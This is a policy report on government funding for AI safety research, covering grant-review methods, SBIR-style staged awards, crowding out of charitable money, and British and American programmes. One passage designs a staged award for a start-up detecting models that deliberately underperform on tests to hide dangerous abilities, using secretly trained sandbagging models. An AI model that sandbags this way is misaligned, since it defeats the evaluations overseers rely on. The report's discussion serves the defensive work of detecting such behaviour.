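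Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models on 2,267 British applications. The best model agreed with individual reviewers a little less than the reviewers agreed with each other, with average correlations of 0.19 and 0.24. The gap was much wider for members of the final panels, at 0.14 compared with 0.38. These were small models by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may do better. But agreeing with reviewers is a low standard when reviewers are poor at predicting results. A safety funder would also have to worry about using a developer's model to judge proposals that might embarrass that developer.

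### Choosing a method for AI safety

The shortage of reviewers is a bigger problem in AI safety than in medicine. Suppose a call attracts 500 proposals and there are 300 specialists, half of whom are applicants or have a conflict of interest. Each of the other 150 would have to read 10 proposals if every proposal got three reviews, and 40 if every proposal got the twelve needed for good reliability in the example above.

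Many of the remaining specialists will have worked for a frontier developer or received money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest charitable funder. Excluding them all would leave very few. Distributed review would supply more reviewers, but they would be judging their competitors, often ones with rival research agendas. It may be better to have researchers from statistics, computer security and other neighbouring fields check whether the methods are sound. They are less likely to have a stake in the outcome, and the Norwegian data give little reason to think that specialists would agree with one another more. Outsiders would be worse at judging whether a sound project matters, so a programme manager could decide that.

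If review is slow, grants may fund work on models that are already out of date. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, faces the same risk.

No single method suits all safety research, and a funder could sensibly use several.

| What the government wants to fund | Most suitable method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A defined project with accepted measures, such as a better test for a known flaw | Peer review | It is slow and favours work that is ready to start |
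| Ambitious projects on which experts disagree sharply | Several programme managers with separate budgets | Managers may have ties to developers |
| Urgent work on a newly released model | A programme manager making small awards within weeks | There is little time for scrutiny |
| Accomplished researchers moving into safety from other fields | Five-year awards to people | It favours established names |
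| Many small exploratory projects of similar quality | Screening, then a draw, with a cap per researcher | It may miss the best proposals |

A draw would also help the government learn how well its grants work. Under peer review, winners and losers differ from the start, so it is hard to know how much the grant contributed to a winner's later success. In a draw, only chance separates the two groups, so an agency could follow both for several years and compare how many people stayed in safety research, what they published and whether other teams could reproduce their results. It would need to follow the losers as carefully as the winners, and to keep running the draw until it had a few hundred of each.

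## Staged grants for small companies that test AI systems

A funder that struggles to tell good proposals from bad ones can lose less money on the bad ones by paying in stages. The best-known example is the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of it for small companies. Eleven agencies take part, and they committed $4.4 billion in the 2022 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

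A company first competes for an award of up to about $305,000 to find out whether its idea is feasible. If the work goes well, it can apply for up to $2 million to develop the idea further. In the third phase SBIR money stops, and an agency that wants the product pays from its ordinary budget, without having to hold another competition. The government takes no shares in the company and no rights to its inventions.

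Only for-profit companies with fewer than 500 employees can apply, so a nonprofit such as METR cannot. A smaller, related programme requires each company to work with a university or another nonprofit research institution.

### Why a small first award helps

Suppose one in five proposals for a new safety-testing tool would work, but reviewers cannot tell which. Trying out an idea costs $200,000, and building the full tool costs another $1 million. An agency with $6 million could pay for five complete projects and expect one to work. It could instead spend $3 million on fifteen trials, which would identify about three good ideas, and use the other $3 million to build all three. The agency would get about three times as many working tools, even if its reviewers were no better at choosing proposals.

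This assumes that the trial always gives the right answer. If it passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, the same $6 million produces fewer than two working tools. Staging therefore lets the agency start with less information about which ideas are good, but only if it has a good test a few months later.

*Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) argues that small companies are best suited to problems that are cheap to attempt, uncertain and easy to specify. Many SBIR successes are measuring instruments, such as a device that inspects the seams between a fighter jet's panels. Companies tend to neglect such tools because the information they produce is hard to sell. A test for a known flaw in AI models fits this description well, unlike exploratory safety research.

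### What the awards achieved

*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner 1999) compared SBIR winners with similar companies over a decade. The winners were more likely to raise venture capital. They also grew faster, but only in regions that already had plenty of venture investment. Winning several awards did not improve a company's performance.

Wallsten (2000) also used data from the 1980s and found that the programme displaced private funding. Both results can be true if officials pick companies that were going to succeed anyway. The winners will then outgrow similar firms, even though the awards pay for research the companies would have funded themselves.

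In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) found a better comparison in the Department of Energy's records. The department holds competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination. Officials rank about ten applicants per competition, and a separate office decides how many to fund, on average fewer than two. The officials do not know where the cut-off will fall when they rank the applicants, so companies just above and just below it should be closely similar. Comparing them comes close to the random draw that would let an agency measure the effect of its grants.

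The table combines estimates from an earlier version of the paper, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), with those from a report for the department, Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019).

| Outcome | First award (up to $150,000) | Second award (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later raising venture capital | Rises from 10% to 19% | Tiny or negative effect |
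| Employees | 19% more | No significant effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No significant effect |
| Patents, weighted by citations | About 250% more | About 100% more |

The patent figures are the least certain. The National Academies summarise the 2017 paper as showing an increase of at least 30% from a first award, which is far below 250%. The estimates for second awards are also weaker, because too few companies competed for Howell to compare those near the cut-off. She instead compared all winners with all losers, which should overstate the awards' effect if the winners were better companies to begin with, but she still found that the second award had little effect.

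One reason is that many of the best companies had left the program. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-award winners never applied for a second award, and that a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules discouraged them by barring companies from changing their business strategy or letting investors own more than half of the company.

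The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed. Howell concludes that investors were responding to what the companies did with the money, not to the government's approval. For example, Oscilla Power won a first award in May 2011 to test a wave-powered generator, and its chief executive said the results helped it raise $1.6 million that November. Howell's findings are good evidence that a staged programme can work even when the initial choices are poor.

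Howell recommends moving money from second awards to a larger number of first awards. That makes sense when investors are ready to fund companies after the first award, but they are unlikely to fund a test for catastrophic risks that has only a few possible buyers. A safety programme would probably need second awards more than the energy programme did.

Small awards also require a lot of paperwork. Howell's interviews suggest that an application can take one or two employees two months. If all eleven applicants in a typical competition spent that long, they would do 13 to 26 months of work for each award, which funds a nine-month project. A first-stage application for AI safety should therefore be a few pages long.

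### Letting companies choose the problem

The US Air Force used to run SBIR competitions on very specific topics, including one for a substitute for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies close to the cut-off in both kinds of competition, using 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award. (Rathje works for the Air Force.)

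Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it was worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. It did increase the chance of winning more SBIR awards.

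Open competitions attracted younger companies, more of them from technology hubs, but this does not seem to explain all of their advantage over conventional competitions. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that open awards also did much better among the 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition. Conventional topics did better when they were less specific.

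The likely explanation is that companies knew about useful technologies that the Air Force did not, and the same is surely true in AI safety. But the Air Force also has an enormous budget for buying whatever works, and the study measures success by contracts, investment and patents, none of which shows that a technology makes anyone safer. An open call for "AI assurance" would probably attract many tools that companies can already sell, such as checks for hallucinations. A safety funder could instead name a specific risk, such as models that hide their abilities from testers, and let companies choose the method.

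### Companies that live on awards

Most companies in the energy data applied for an SBIR award only once, but seven submitted more than 50 applications each. Critics call companies that rely on repeat awards "SBIR mills". Some evidence supports this criticism. Howell found that the effect of a first-stage award on patents fell by 20% with each award the company had already won. Howell also reports that awards seem to displace private investment among larger companies that win many of them.

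Defenders reply that frequent winners take on different work. Myers and colleagues cite a study in which companies with more previous awards were less successful commercially, but those with more awards for related technology were more successful. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by three participants in official reviews of SBIR, argues that the military needs experienced small firms that can respond to its changing needs. Myers and colleagues find that frequent winners' share of awards has stayed flat across the whole programme, while Howell and colleagues find that defence awards have become more concentrated.

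Mills would be difficult to identify in AI safety, where a company might depend on government money because nobody else will pay for its work. The number of awards a company has won is therefore a poor test. A better test would be whether anyone outside the programme has used what the company built.

The dispute over mills helped to stop the programme for six months. SBIR's authority expired on September 30, 2025, and agencies could not make new awards. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs the Senate's small business committee, insisted on reforms, including a lifetime limit of $75 million per company. The committee's senior Democrat, Ed Markey, wanted to extend the programme unchanged for a year while they negotiated. An adviser to SBIR companies said in March 2026 that her clients were "running on fumes" (Zhang 2026, *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*).

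The two senators compromised on the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, which President Trump signed on April 13, 2026. It extends SBIR to September 30, 2031, and agencies can spend money left over from 2026 in the following year (Crowell, *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*, 2026). For the programme as a whole, the lapse was therefore mostly a delay. But a start-up with five employees and no other income may not survive a six-month delay, and a programme for AI assurance would have many such companies.

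The law drops the lifetime limit and instead requires agencies to limit the number of proposals from each company, starting in the 2027 budget year. Agencies can apply the limit per year, per call for proposals or per topic. Defence officials have indicated that they will choose a limit per topic, which is close to what they already do, so the change may have little effect on the mills.

The law also creates awards of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a second-stage award and can match the money with new private or other government funding. Agencies may spend up to 0.5% of their outside research budgets on these awards, which is nearly a sixth of their SBIR money. Howell's evidence supports making more small awards to new companies instead.

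### Britain's fund for AI assurance

AI assurance is the independent testing, auditing and certification of AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, which it values at about £1 billion. It also says that the companies' work is of unclear quality and that they have little commercial incentive to invest in new methods. To address these problems, it announces an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

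In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, describes the centre as a central pillar of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund but does not explain how much of the centre's money comes from the fund. If all of it does, only £500,000 is left for anyone else. The fund's entry in a policy database, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still gave the total as £11 million in July 2026 and listed no awards to companies. Companies may therefore have received little or nothing directly from the fund.

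In 2024 the Fairness Innovation Challenge, an earlier British scheme, divided just over £500,000 among four teams that were developing ways to audit AI for bias.

Funding a measurement centre is reasonable, because start-ups cannot easily prove that their tests work until somebody trustworthy can check them. The centre is also supposed to give start-ups technical support. But it does not replace awards to companies, since a start-up still has to pay its staff while it develops a test for the centre to check.

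### Customers, access and independence

The hardest part of SBIR often comes after the second award, when a company has a working prototype and needs a buyer. Defence companies can sell to the military. According to *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, they eventually attract more than four dollars of other defence funding for every SBIR dollar. The Department of Energy, by contrast, does not buy the technologies it supports through SBIR.

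AI assurance is currently closer to energy, because a bank or hospital may see no reason to pay for a test unless a regulator or insurer asks for it. The government could be the first customer by paying for tests of the AI systems its own departments use, or it could offer other buyers a purchase guarantee.

Start-ups also need access to the models they test. The British roadmap reports that companies often refuse to share information with assurers because they fear exposing trade secrets or creating security risks. A grant does not solve this problem, so the funder should arrange access before it makes the second award. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments for testing a model without exposing confidential information.

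A developer can withdraw the access it grants, which threatens the tester's independence. If a start-up earns £1.5 million of its £2 million annual income from one developer, a damaging report could cost it three-quarters of that income. The American rule on matching funds could make this worse if a developer supplied the private money, because it would then be an investor in a company that tests its models. A safety programme should accept matching funds only from organisations other than developers, such as insurers, banks and charities.

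A limit on how much a start-up can earn from any one developer would also help. But it could not be very strict at first, because there are so few developers that some good companies would run out of customers.

### A three-stage award for an evaluation start-up

The programme might work as follows for a start-up that wants to detect when an AI model deliberately does badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability.

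| Stage | Award | What the company does | What it must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | £100,000 for three months | Tests 20 small models, of which a public laboratory has secretly trained 10 to hide an ability | Catches at least 8 of the 10, with no more than one false alarm |
| 2. Development | £750,000 for a year | Tests advanced models from two developers in a secure enclave | Catches 7 in 10 cases that a separate team created by new methods, and outsiders can reproduce the results |
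| 3. First use | A one-year contract from an ordinary government budget | Runs the test for public bodies | At least two customers other than developers renew at full price |

A company that guessed would pass the first stage less than once in 300 attempts. But a company could pass by detecting a quirk in how the laboratory trained the models, so a different team sets the second test using new methods. Even passing the second test cannot prove that the tool would catch a model that learned on its own to hide its abilities.

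The third criterion suits tests that many organisations need. The AI Security Institute might be the only customer for a test of catastrophic risks, and its decision to keep using the test would then have to be enough to meet the criterion. The agency should decide on each further award within about a month, because a small company cannot keep its researchers for long without income.

With £11 million, a government could make 30 first awards totalling £3 million and six second awards totalling £4.5 million, leaving £3.5 million for contracts. A budget of £500,000 would cover five first awards but leave nothing for the companies that passed.

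## Whether public grants displace private and charitable money

A government that pays for 30 feasibility awards may get fewer than 30 extra projects, because other funders might have paid for some of them anyway. Economists measure this with the crowding-out rate, the fall in other funding for each unit of public funding. If a government gives $10 million in grants and other funders give $3 million less as a result, the rate is 30% and the field gains $7 million. If they give $3 million more instead, the rate is −30%, which is called crowding in.

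In the classic theory, donors care only about the total that a cause receives, so they cut their gifts by the full amount of any grant. Donors who also enjoy the act of giving cut back less. Other funding can fall even if donors don't react to the grant, because recipients with full budgets may stop asking for money. Like tax credits, grants can raise researchers' pay without adding research.

Suppose 300 safety specialists earn $300,000 each, or $90 million in all, and employers spend the extra $7 million on hiring. If nobody else can do the work, employers can only poach from one another, so pay rises by about 8% and the amount of research stays the same. If higher pay attracts newcomers, the share of the money that buys extra research is roughly:

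- ε / (1 + ε)

Here ε is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. If ε is 3, three-quarters of the money buys research. If it is 1, only half does, and the original $10 million in grants produces $3.5 million of extra research.

### Charities and universities

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 to follow 8,062 American charities, mostly providers of social services. They estimated that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations to a charity by $727. The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which lowered donations by $772, while donors responded to the grant itself by giving $45 more. After counting the savings on fundraising, the charity was only $410 better off.

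Charities may cut fundraising even though it brings in more than $5 for every $1 spent, because managers often dislike it and donors distrust charities that spend a lot on it. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations. This could work because the donors are still willing to give.

The 73% estimate depends on correcting for the fact that popular charities attract both grants and gifts, which can hide any displacement of gifts by grants. In an earlier study, Payne found no crowding out in a simple comparison and about 50% after the correction. The sample also excludes charities that never reported any fundraising. These have no fundraising to cut when they receive grants, so the rate for all charities may be lower than 73%.

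British lottery grants had a better result. In *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) examined 5,071 applications to a programme whose average award was about £150,000, usually for a new project. Assessors scored the applications, but committees did not follow the scores strictly, so one charity could win a grant while another with the same score did not. Comparing such charities works like Howell's comparison of energy companies near the cut-off, unless the committees knew something about their prospects that the scores didn't reflect.

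Among these near-misses, each £1 of grant raised the total income of small charities (those with £10,000 to £100,000 a year) by 97p over five years, so there was almost no crowding out. For medium-sized charities, with up to £1 million a year, the estimate was £1.11. However, the margin of error runs from about 20p to £2, so the true effect could be anything from heavy crowding out to strong crowding in. After three years the figure for medium-sized charities was only 48p, so a shorter study would have suggested much more crowding out.

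The grants had no detectable effect on the income of larger charities, but a typical grant was less than 1% of the largest charities' annual income. Some AI safety nonprofits are this large. FAR.AI, a single research group, secured over $30 million in funding commitments in one year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

The evidence from universities is mixed. Payne (2001), in *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations*, found that an extra dollar of federal research money increased donations by 65 cents at research universities. It reduced them by 9 cents at universities that award nothing higher than a master's degree, and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges. Payne suggests that donations may rise because donors learn from peer review which research is good. Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research Grants Crowding out and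 Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, used records of every donation to one large public university. National Science Foundation grants brought in more but smaller donations, while other federal research money had no visible effect.

### Companies and the pay of researchers

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results on whether public research money displaces companies' own spending. Eleven found that it did. The split depends on the level of the data: nine of the 19 results for individual firms or smaller units showed displacement, but only two of the 14 for whole industries or countries. (Wallsten's finding that SBIR awards displaced private funding is also from firm-level data.)

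Pay may explain part of the gap. If public spending raises scientists' salaries, companies spend more on research even if they hire no one new, and this appears in national statistics as crowding in. A promising technology can also attract both public and private money without either causing the other.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that conventional estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that receive no public money have to pay the higher wages too. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (2025) also finds that the supply of American researchers responds little to pay.

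*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) came closer to an experiment. Military research budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, and some industries always get a larger share than others. The study used these swings to separate the effect of public money from the effect of promising technology. Across 26 industries in the world's richer countries, a 10% increase in public research money led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money on research. Among French firms, the increase was 1.2%, barely distinguishable from zero.

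These percentages are easy to misread because a small percentage of a large research budget is a lot of money. The French figure means that an extra €1 of public money brought in about €0.85 of private money. The industry-level estimate implies about 64 cents per dollar in American aerospace, but $6 in the average industry, where companies spend about twelve times as much on research as the government gives them.

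Moretti and colleagues also found that the number of research staff at companies grew much more than their pay did, which suggests that the problem Goolsbee identified is not universal. An industry can recruit engineers from other industries or from abroad, but a specialism with a few hundred experts is harder to expand quickly in this way.

They also roughly compared grants with tax credits. They estimated that the American research credit, which then cost $11.3 billion a year, raised total research spending by $14.2 billion, and that the same money spent on grants would raise it by $30.7 billion. The advantage of grants comes from assuming that other grants would crowd in private money as effectively as defence funding does, which is doubtful for grants to nonprofits.

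### Why the results differ

The table converts the main estimates into crowding-out rates. A negative rate means crowding in.

| Public money | Crowding-out rate | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants to American charities | 73% | Managers cut fundraising |
| Lottery grants to small British charities | 3% | Grants paid for new projects that had no other funder |
| Federal research money at liberal arts colleges | 45% | Donors saw less need to give |
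| Federal research money at research universities | −65% | Grants reassured donors about quality |
| Public research money at French firms | −85% | Firms could reuse laboratories and knowledge in their own products |

The last reason applies to a start-up that sells AI assurance but not to a nonprofit with nothing to sell, since a better test can bring the start-up customers and investors.

Reassurance about quality matters most to donors who cannot judge research themselves, such as a university's alumni. Foundations are usually better informed. Andreoni and Payne found some evidence that Canadian charities with government grants received less from other foundations. Andreoni and colleagues cite this as a sign that foundations learn little new from a grant. Government grants may therefore do little to attract charitable money to AI safety, where most of it comes from specialists.

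### How much charities already give

Charitable funders were paying for AI safety research well before governments took an interest, and they still give far more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists the main funders and gives these figures for the largest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
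| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the total is about $550 million in 2025 and is expected to be about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to just over half, but the three largest funders still account for about 90% of the money expected in 2026.

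Many of these numbers are best guesses, and the list counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and confirms that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's figure probably includes work on biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. The totals also cover much more than research. If the field has only a few hundred specialists, $1.8 billion would be several million dollars for each, so either much of the money goes to computing, training and policy work, or the headcount is out of date.

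Charitable money can move quickly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant the funder's biggest for technical safety yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution has no other funder yet.

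That is roughly four times the total budget of Britain's Alignment Project, which includes charitable and corporate money. A new public programme of $30 million would add less than 2% to what the charities expect to give in 2026.

Companies also support outside research, sometimes with free services instead of cash. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own product, Tinker, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. A researcher with a public computing grant might not apply. This would count as crowding out, although the credits probably cost the company less than their face value.

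### Replacing charitable money or drawing it in

Suppose a safety nonprofit needs $5 million, which Coefficient Giving would have supplied in full. The government gives it $1 million, so Coefficient Giving gives $4 million. The nonprofit still has $5 million, so a study of its accounts would report a crowding-out rate of 100%. But if Coefficient Giving spends the $1 million it saved on another safety group, total funding for AI safety still rises by $1 million. If it spends the money on one of its other causes, such as global health, safety funding stays the same, though the money still does some good.

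The first outcome looks more likely at present. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals, and says staff time is its main limit. If a public grant funds a proposal that its staff would otherwise have reviewed, they can consider another instead. This could change if its budget shrank or good proposals ran out.

Reduced fundraising is also a smaller part of the problem than it was for the American charities. A safety nonprofit may need to persuade only one or two foundations, which can decide within weeks, so it saves little effort by not asking. A public grant could still displace foundation money if the nonprofit asks for less, because a well-informed foundation gives exactly the amount requested.

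More of the money could be wasted if it raises pay without adding researchers. Charitable funding is set to triple in a year, but the number of experienced researchers cannot grow that fast. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. Publicly funded projects that keep to university pay scales may struggle to hire anyone, while those that match Resolution's pay may mostly hire people from other safety groups.

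Higher pay adds to safety research when it attracts someone from capability research or another field, but not when it moves someone from a developer's safety team to a nonprofit. Public money for training avoids much of this problem because it increases the supply of researchers.

A government can also try to attract private money by asking for matching funds. The Alignment Project began with over £15 million in July 2025, and the AI Security Institute announced another £12 million alongside new partners in February 2026. This shows that other funders will join a government programme, but they might have spent the money on safety anyway. If a government offers $10 million on condition that donors match it, and the donors had already planned to spend $6 million of their share on safety, the programme has attracted only $4 million in new private money for safety.

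Matching would be most useful for attracting donors who have not yet decided what to support. Resolution expects an enormous inflow of money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock-market listing. A matching rule would mostly send nonprofits that already depend on Coefficient Giving back to that funder, giving it influence over how the government spends its money.

### How to measure the rate

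No study seems to have measured the crowding-out rate for AI safety. An agency could measure it with the same partial lottery that would help it judge its grants. Applicants would agree beforehand to report for five years, whether they won or lost, on their income by source, fundraising costs, staff numbers and pay. An agency that did not want to draw lots could compare near-misses, as Andreoni and colleagues did.

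Comparing winners with losers could overstate crowding out, because donors may shift money to the losers. Suppose the government gives the winners $10 million, and Coefficient Giving responds by moving $3 million from the winners to the losers. The winners then gain $7 million and the losers $3 million. The gap is only $4 million, which looks like a crowding-out rate of 60%, although the field has gained the full $10 million.

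To detect this, the agency could ask the main funders to record confidentially, before the draw, what they would give each applicant if it won and if it lost. It could then compare those plans with what the funders gave. This would be hard in most fields but easier in AI safety, where five funders supply nearly all the charitable money. The data on staff and pay would show whether the grants had added researchers or just raised their pay.

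The results would still be imprecise. The lottery study had 1,490 near-miss applications from medium-sized charities, and its estimates could not distinguish crowding out from crowding in. An evaluation of a safety programme with a few hundred applicants could detect only very large effects, unless several countries ran similar draws and pooled their data.

### Whether developers would spend less

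Public and charitable money could also lead frontier developers to cut their own safety spending. In Tsoy's model, customer firms do less safety training when their supplier does more. A developer that has already decided how much safety it needs could likewise do less when outsiders do more. If a publicly funded team publishes a test that would have cost the developer $4 million to create, the developer can spend that money on capability research instead.

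Public grants might also lead an AI developer to spend more on safety, because a good published test gives its engineers something to build on. David and colleagues describe a study by Toole which found that when the stock of public basic research grew by 10%, drug companies' own research grew by about 5% six to eight years later. But a drug company can sell what it develops from public science, while an AI developer earns little from preventing rare disasters, and six years is a very long time in AI.

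OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. In the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an OpenAI vice president said the gift complements the company's internal alignment work. This may well be true, but checking it would require seeing several years of OpenAI's safety budgets.

Developers may also lose staff to charitably funded projects. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of frontier companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and it is looking for founders to fund. If ten safety researchers leave a developer to start a nonprofit and the developer does not replace them, charitable spending rises but the amount of safety research does not. The move could still be worthwhile, because the researchers would be freer to publish results that embarrass their former employer.

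Governments could watch for such cuts by requiring developers to report every year the staff and computing power they devote to safety research. Governments would need the amounts as well as the shares. If a developer's total research compute doubled and its safety compute grew by half, the safety share would fall from 6% to 4.5% even though the developer was doing more safety research.

The risk is smallest for research that developers would not have paid for anyway, such as studies that might embarrass them.

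## The record of government grants for AI safety

Governments have made grants specifically for AI safety research only since about 2023, and the best-documented programmes are British. Their records show that many more researchers seek grants than receive them. There is very little evidence yet on whether the research has made AI safer.

### The United States

In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for university research on making machine-learning systems safe. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid part of the cost. The programme does not seem to have become permanent.

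In July 2025 the White House called for funding for research on AI alignment and related problems, a week before Britain launched its largest grant programme, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But only Congress can appropriate the money. That December, Representative Kevin Kiley introduced H.R. 6402, a bill on safety research grants. The bill would direct the National Academy of Sciences to write ethical principles for AI research and design a grant programme for safer AI, according to the bill-summary site congress.wiki. The Academy would have a year to send Congress a proposal with a budget, a timetable and a method of choosing projects.

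The bill would therefore produce a plan rather than grants. Even if Congress had passed it on the day Kiley introduced it, the plan would not have been due until December 2026, and Congress would still have had to approve the money. The bill had made no progress by May 2026. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

congress.wiki also warns that the new programme could duplicate existing federal research funding and that industry could have too much influence on the principles. The second problem would matter more if the Academy then used those principles to decide which research deserved a grant.

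### Britain's smaller grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its first grant scheme at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. These systemic safety grants pay for research on what could go wrong as hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI. AISI's *Grants* reports that the institute chose 20 projects, which were still under way in May 2026. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, lists £4 million for the first phase, out of a planned £8.5 million, so the average grant was about £200,000. AISI was not taking applications for the rest of the money in May.

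In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund for research on threats such as cyber-attacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total as £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 grants. AISI planned to complete the application process in about eight to ten weeks, which is quick for a government. It would answer a short first application within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks helping successful applicants write a full proposal, and decide within another four.

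AISI's Challenge Fund is for research that would not otherwise happen. This is the right test but hard to apply, because applicants know much better than AISI whether a charity would have paid for the work. AISI could learn more by checking later which rejected projects went ahead. But it has published little about the winners. In May 2026 its grants page still advertised a webinar from the previous June and listed no Challenge Fund awards.

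AISI normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. A four-person nonprofit that spends £40,000 a month would therefore have to cover the first month itself, and probably some of the second month's costs while officials process its report. A university can easily afford this, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances. It could offer one to every small organisation at little risk, since it would lose at most a month or two of funding on each.

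### ARIA's change of emphasis

Britain's largest programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund ambitious research under programme directors, much as ARPA-E does for energy in the United States.

For a highly theoretical part of the programme, ARIA asked mathematicians and computer scientists to design languages that describe a system and its safety rules precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that an AI controller will obey the rules. Such a proof might show that an AI running a power grid will never overload a line, provided the description of the grid is accurate. Some of the grants went to independent researchers, whom most public funders exclude.

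The emphasis has since moved towards using AI to protect other systems. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* described the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they control. The programme's only open call was for cybersecurity. At least eleven of the theory projects were still active and at least seven had closed, although some of those may have finished on schedule.

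There are good technical reasons for the shift. AI models have become much better at mathematics and programming, so they may be able to write proofs that once looked far too laborious. A director who can redirect a programme's money is well placed to use such an advance. But software that protects a power station from hackers is useful whether or not anyone can control the most advanced AI models. If the programme continues in this direction, more of its £59 million will go to resilience and less to safety research in the narrower sense. Giving a director this freedom can therefore weaken a programme's focus on AI safety as well as improve it.

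### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest test so far of demand for government safety grants. AISI launched it in July 2025 with public, charitable and corporate funders. Universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply for grants, normally of £50,000 to £1 million, and could also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI judged the forms on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to do the work. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert AISI assigned to help them. A panel that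 did not include the sponsors assessed the full proposals.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, compared with 19% for the British Academy's small grants. The first stage eliminated seven in eight applicants, and 59% of those shortlisted won a grant.

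The short form probably saved a lot of work. Suppose it took three days to complete and a full proposal took twenty. Full proposals from all 800 applicants would have taken 16,000 working days. Short forms from everyone, followed by full proposals from the 101 shortlisted, would have taken about 4,400. But AISI had the least information when it made its most important decision, which was whom to shortlist, and it planned to decide within a week of the deadline. If every applicant used the full word limit, its staff had nearly a million words to assess. Such a quick review of short forms may be enough to reject weak or irrelevant proposals, but it is a poor way to find a brilliant idea that looks odd at first.

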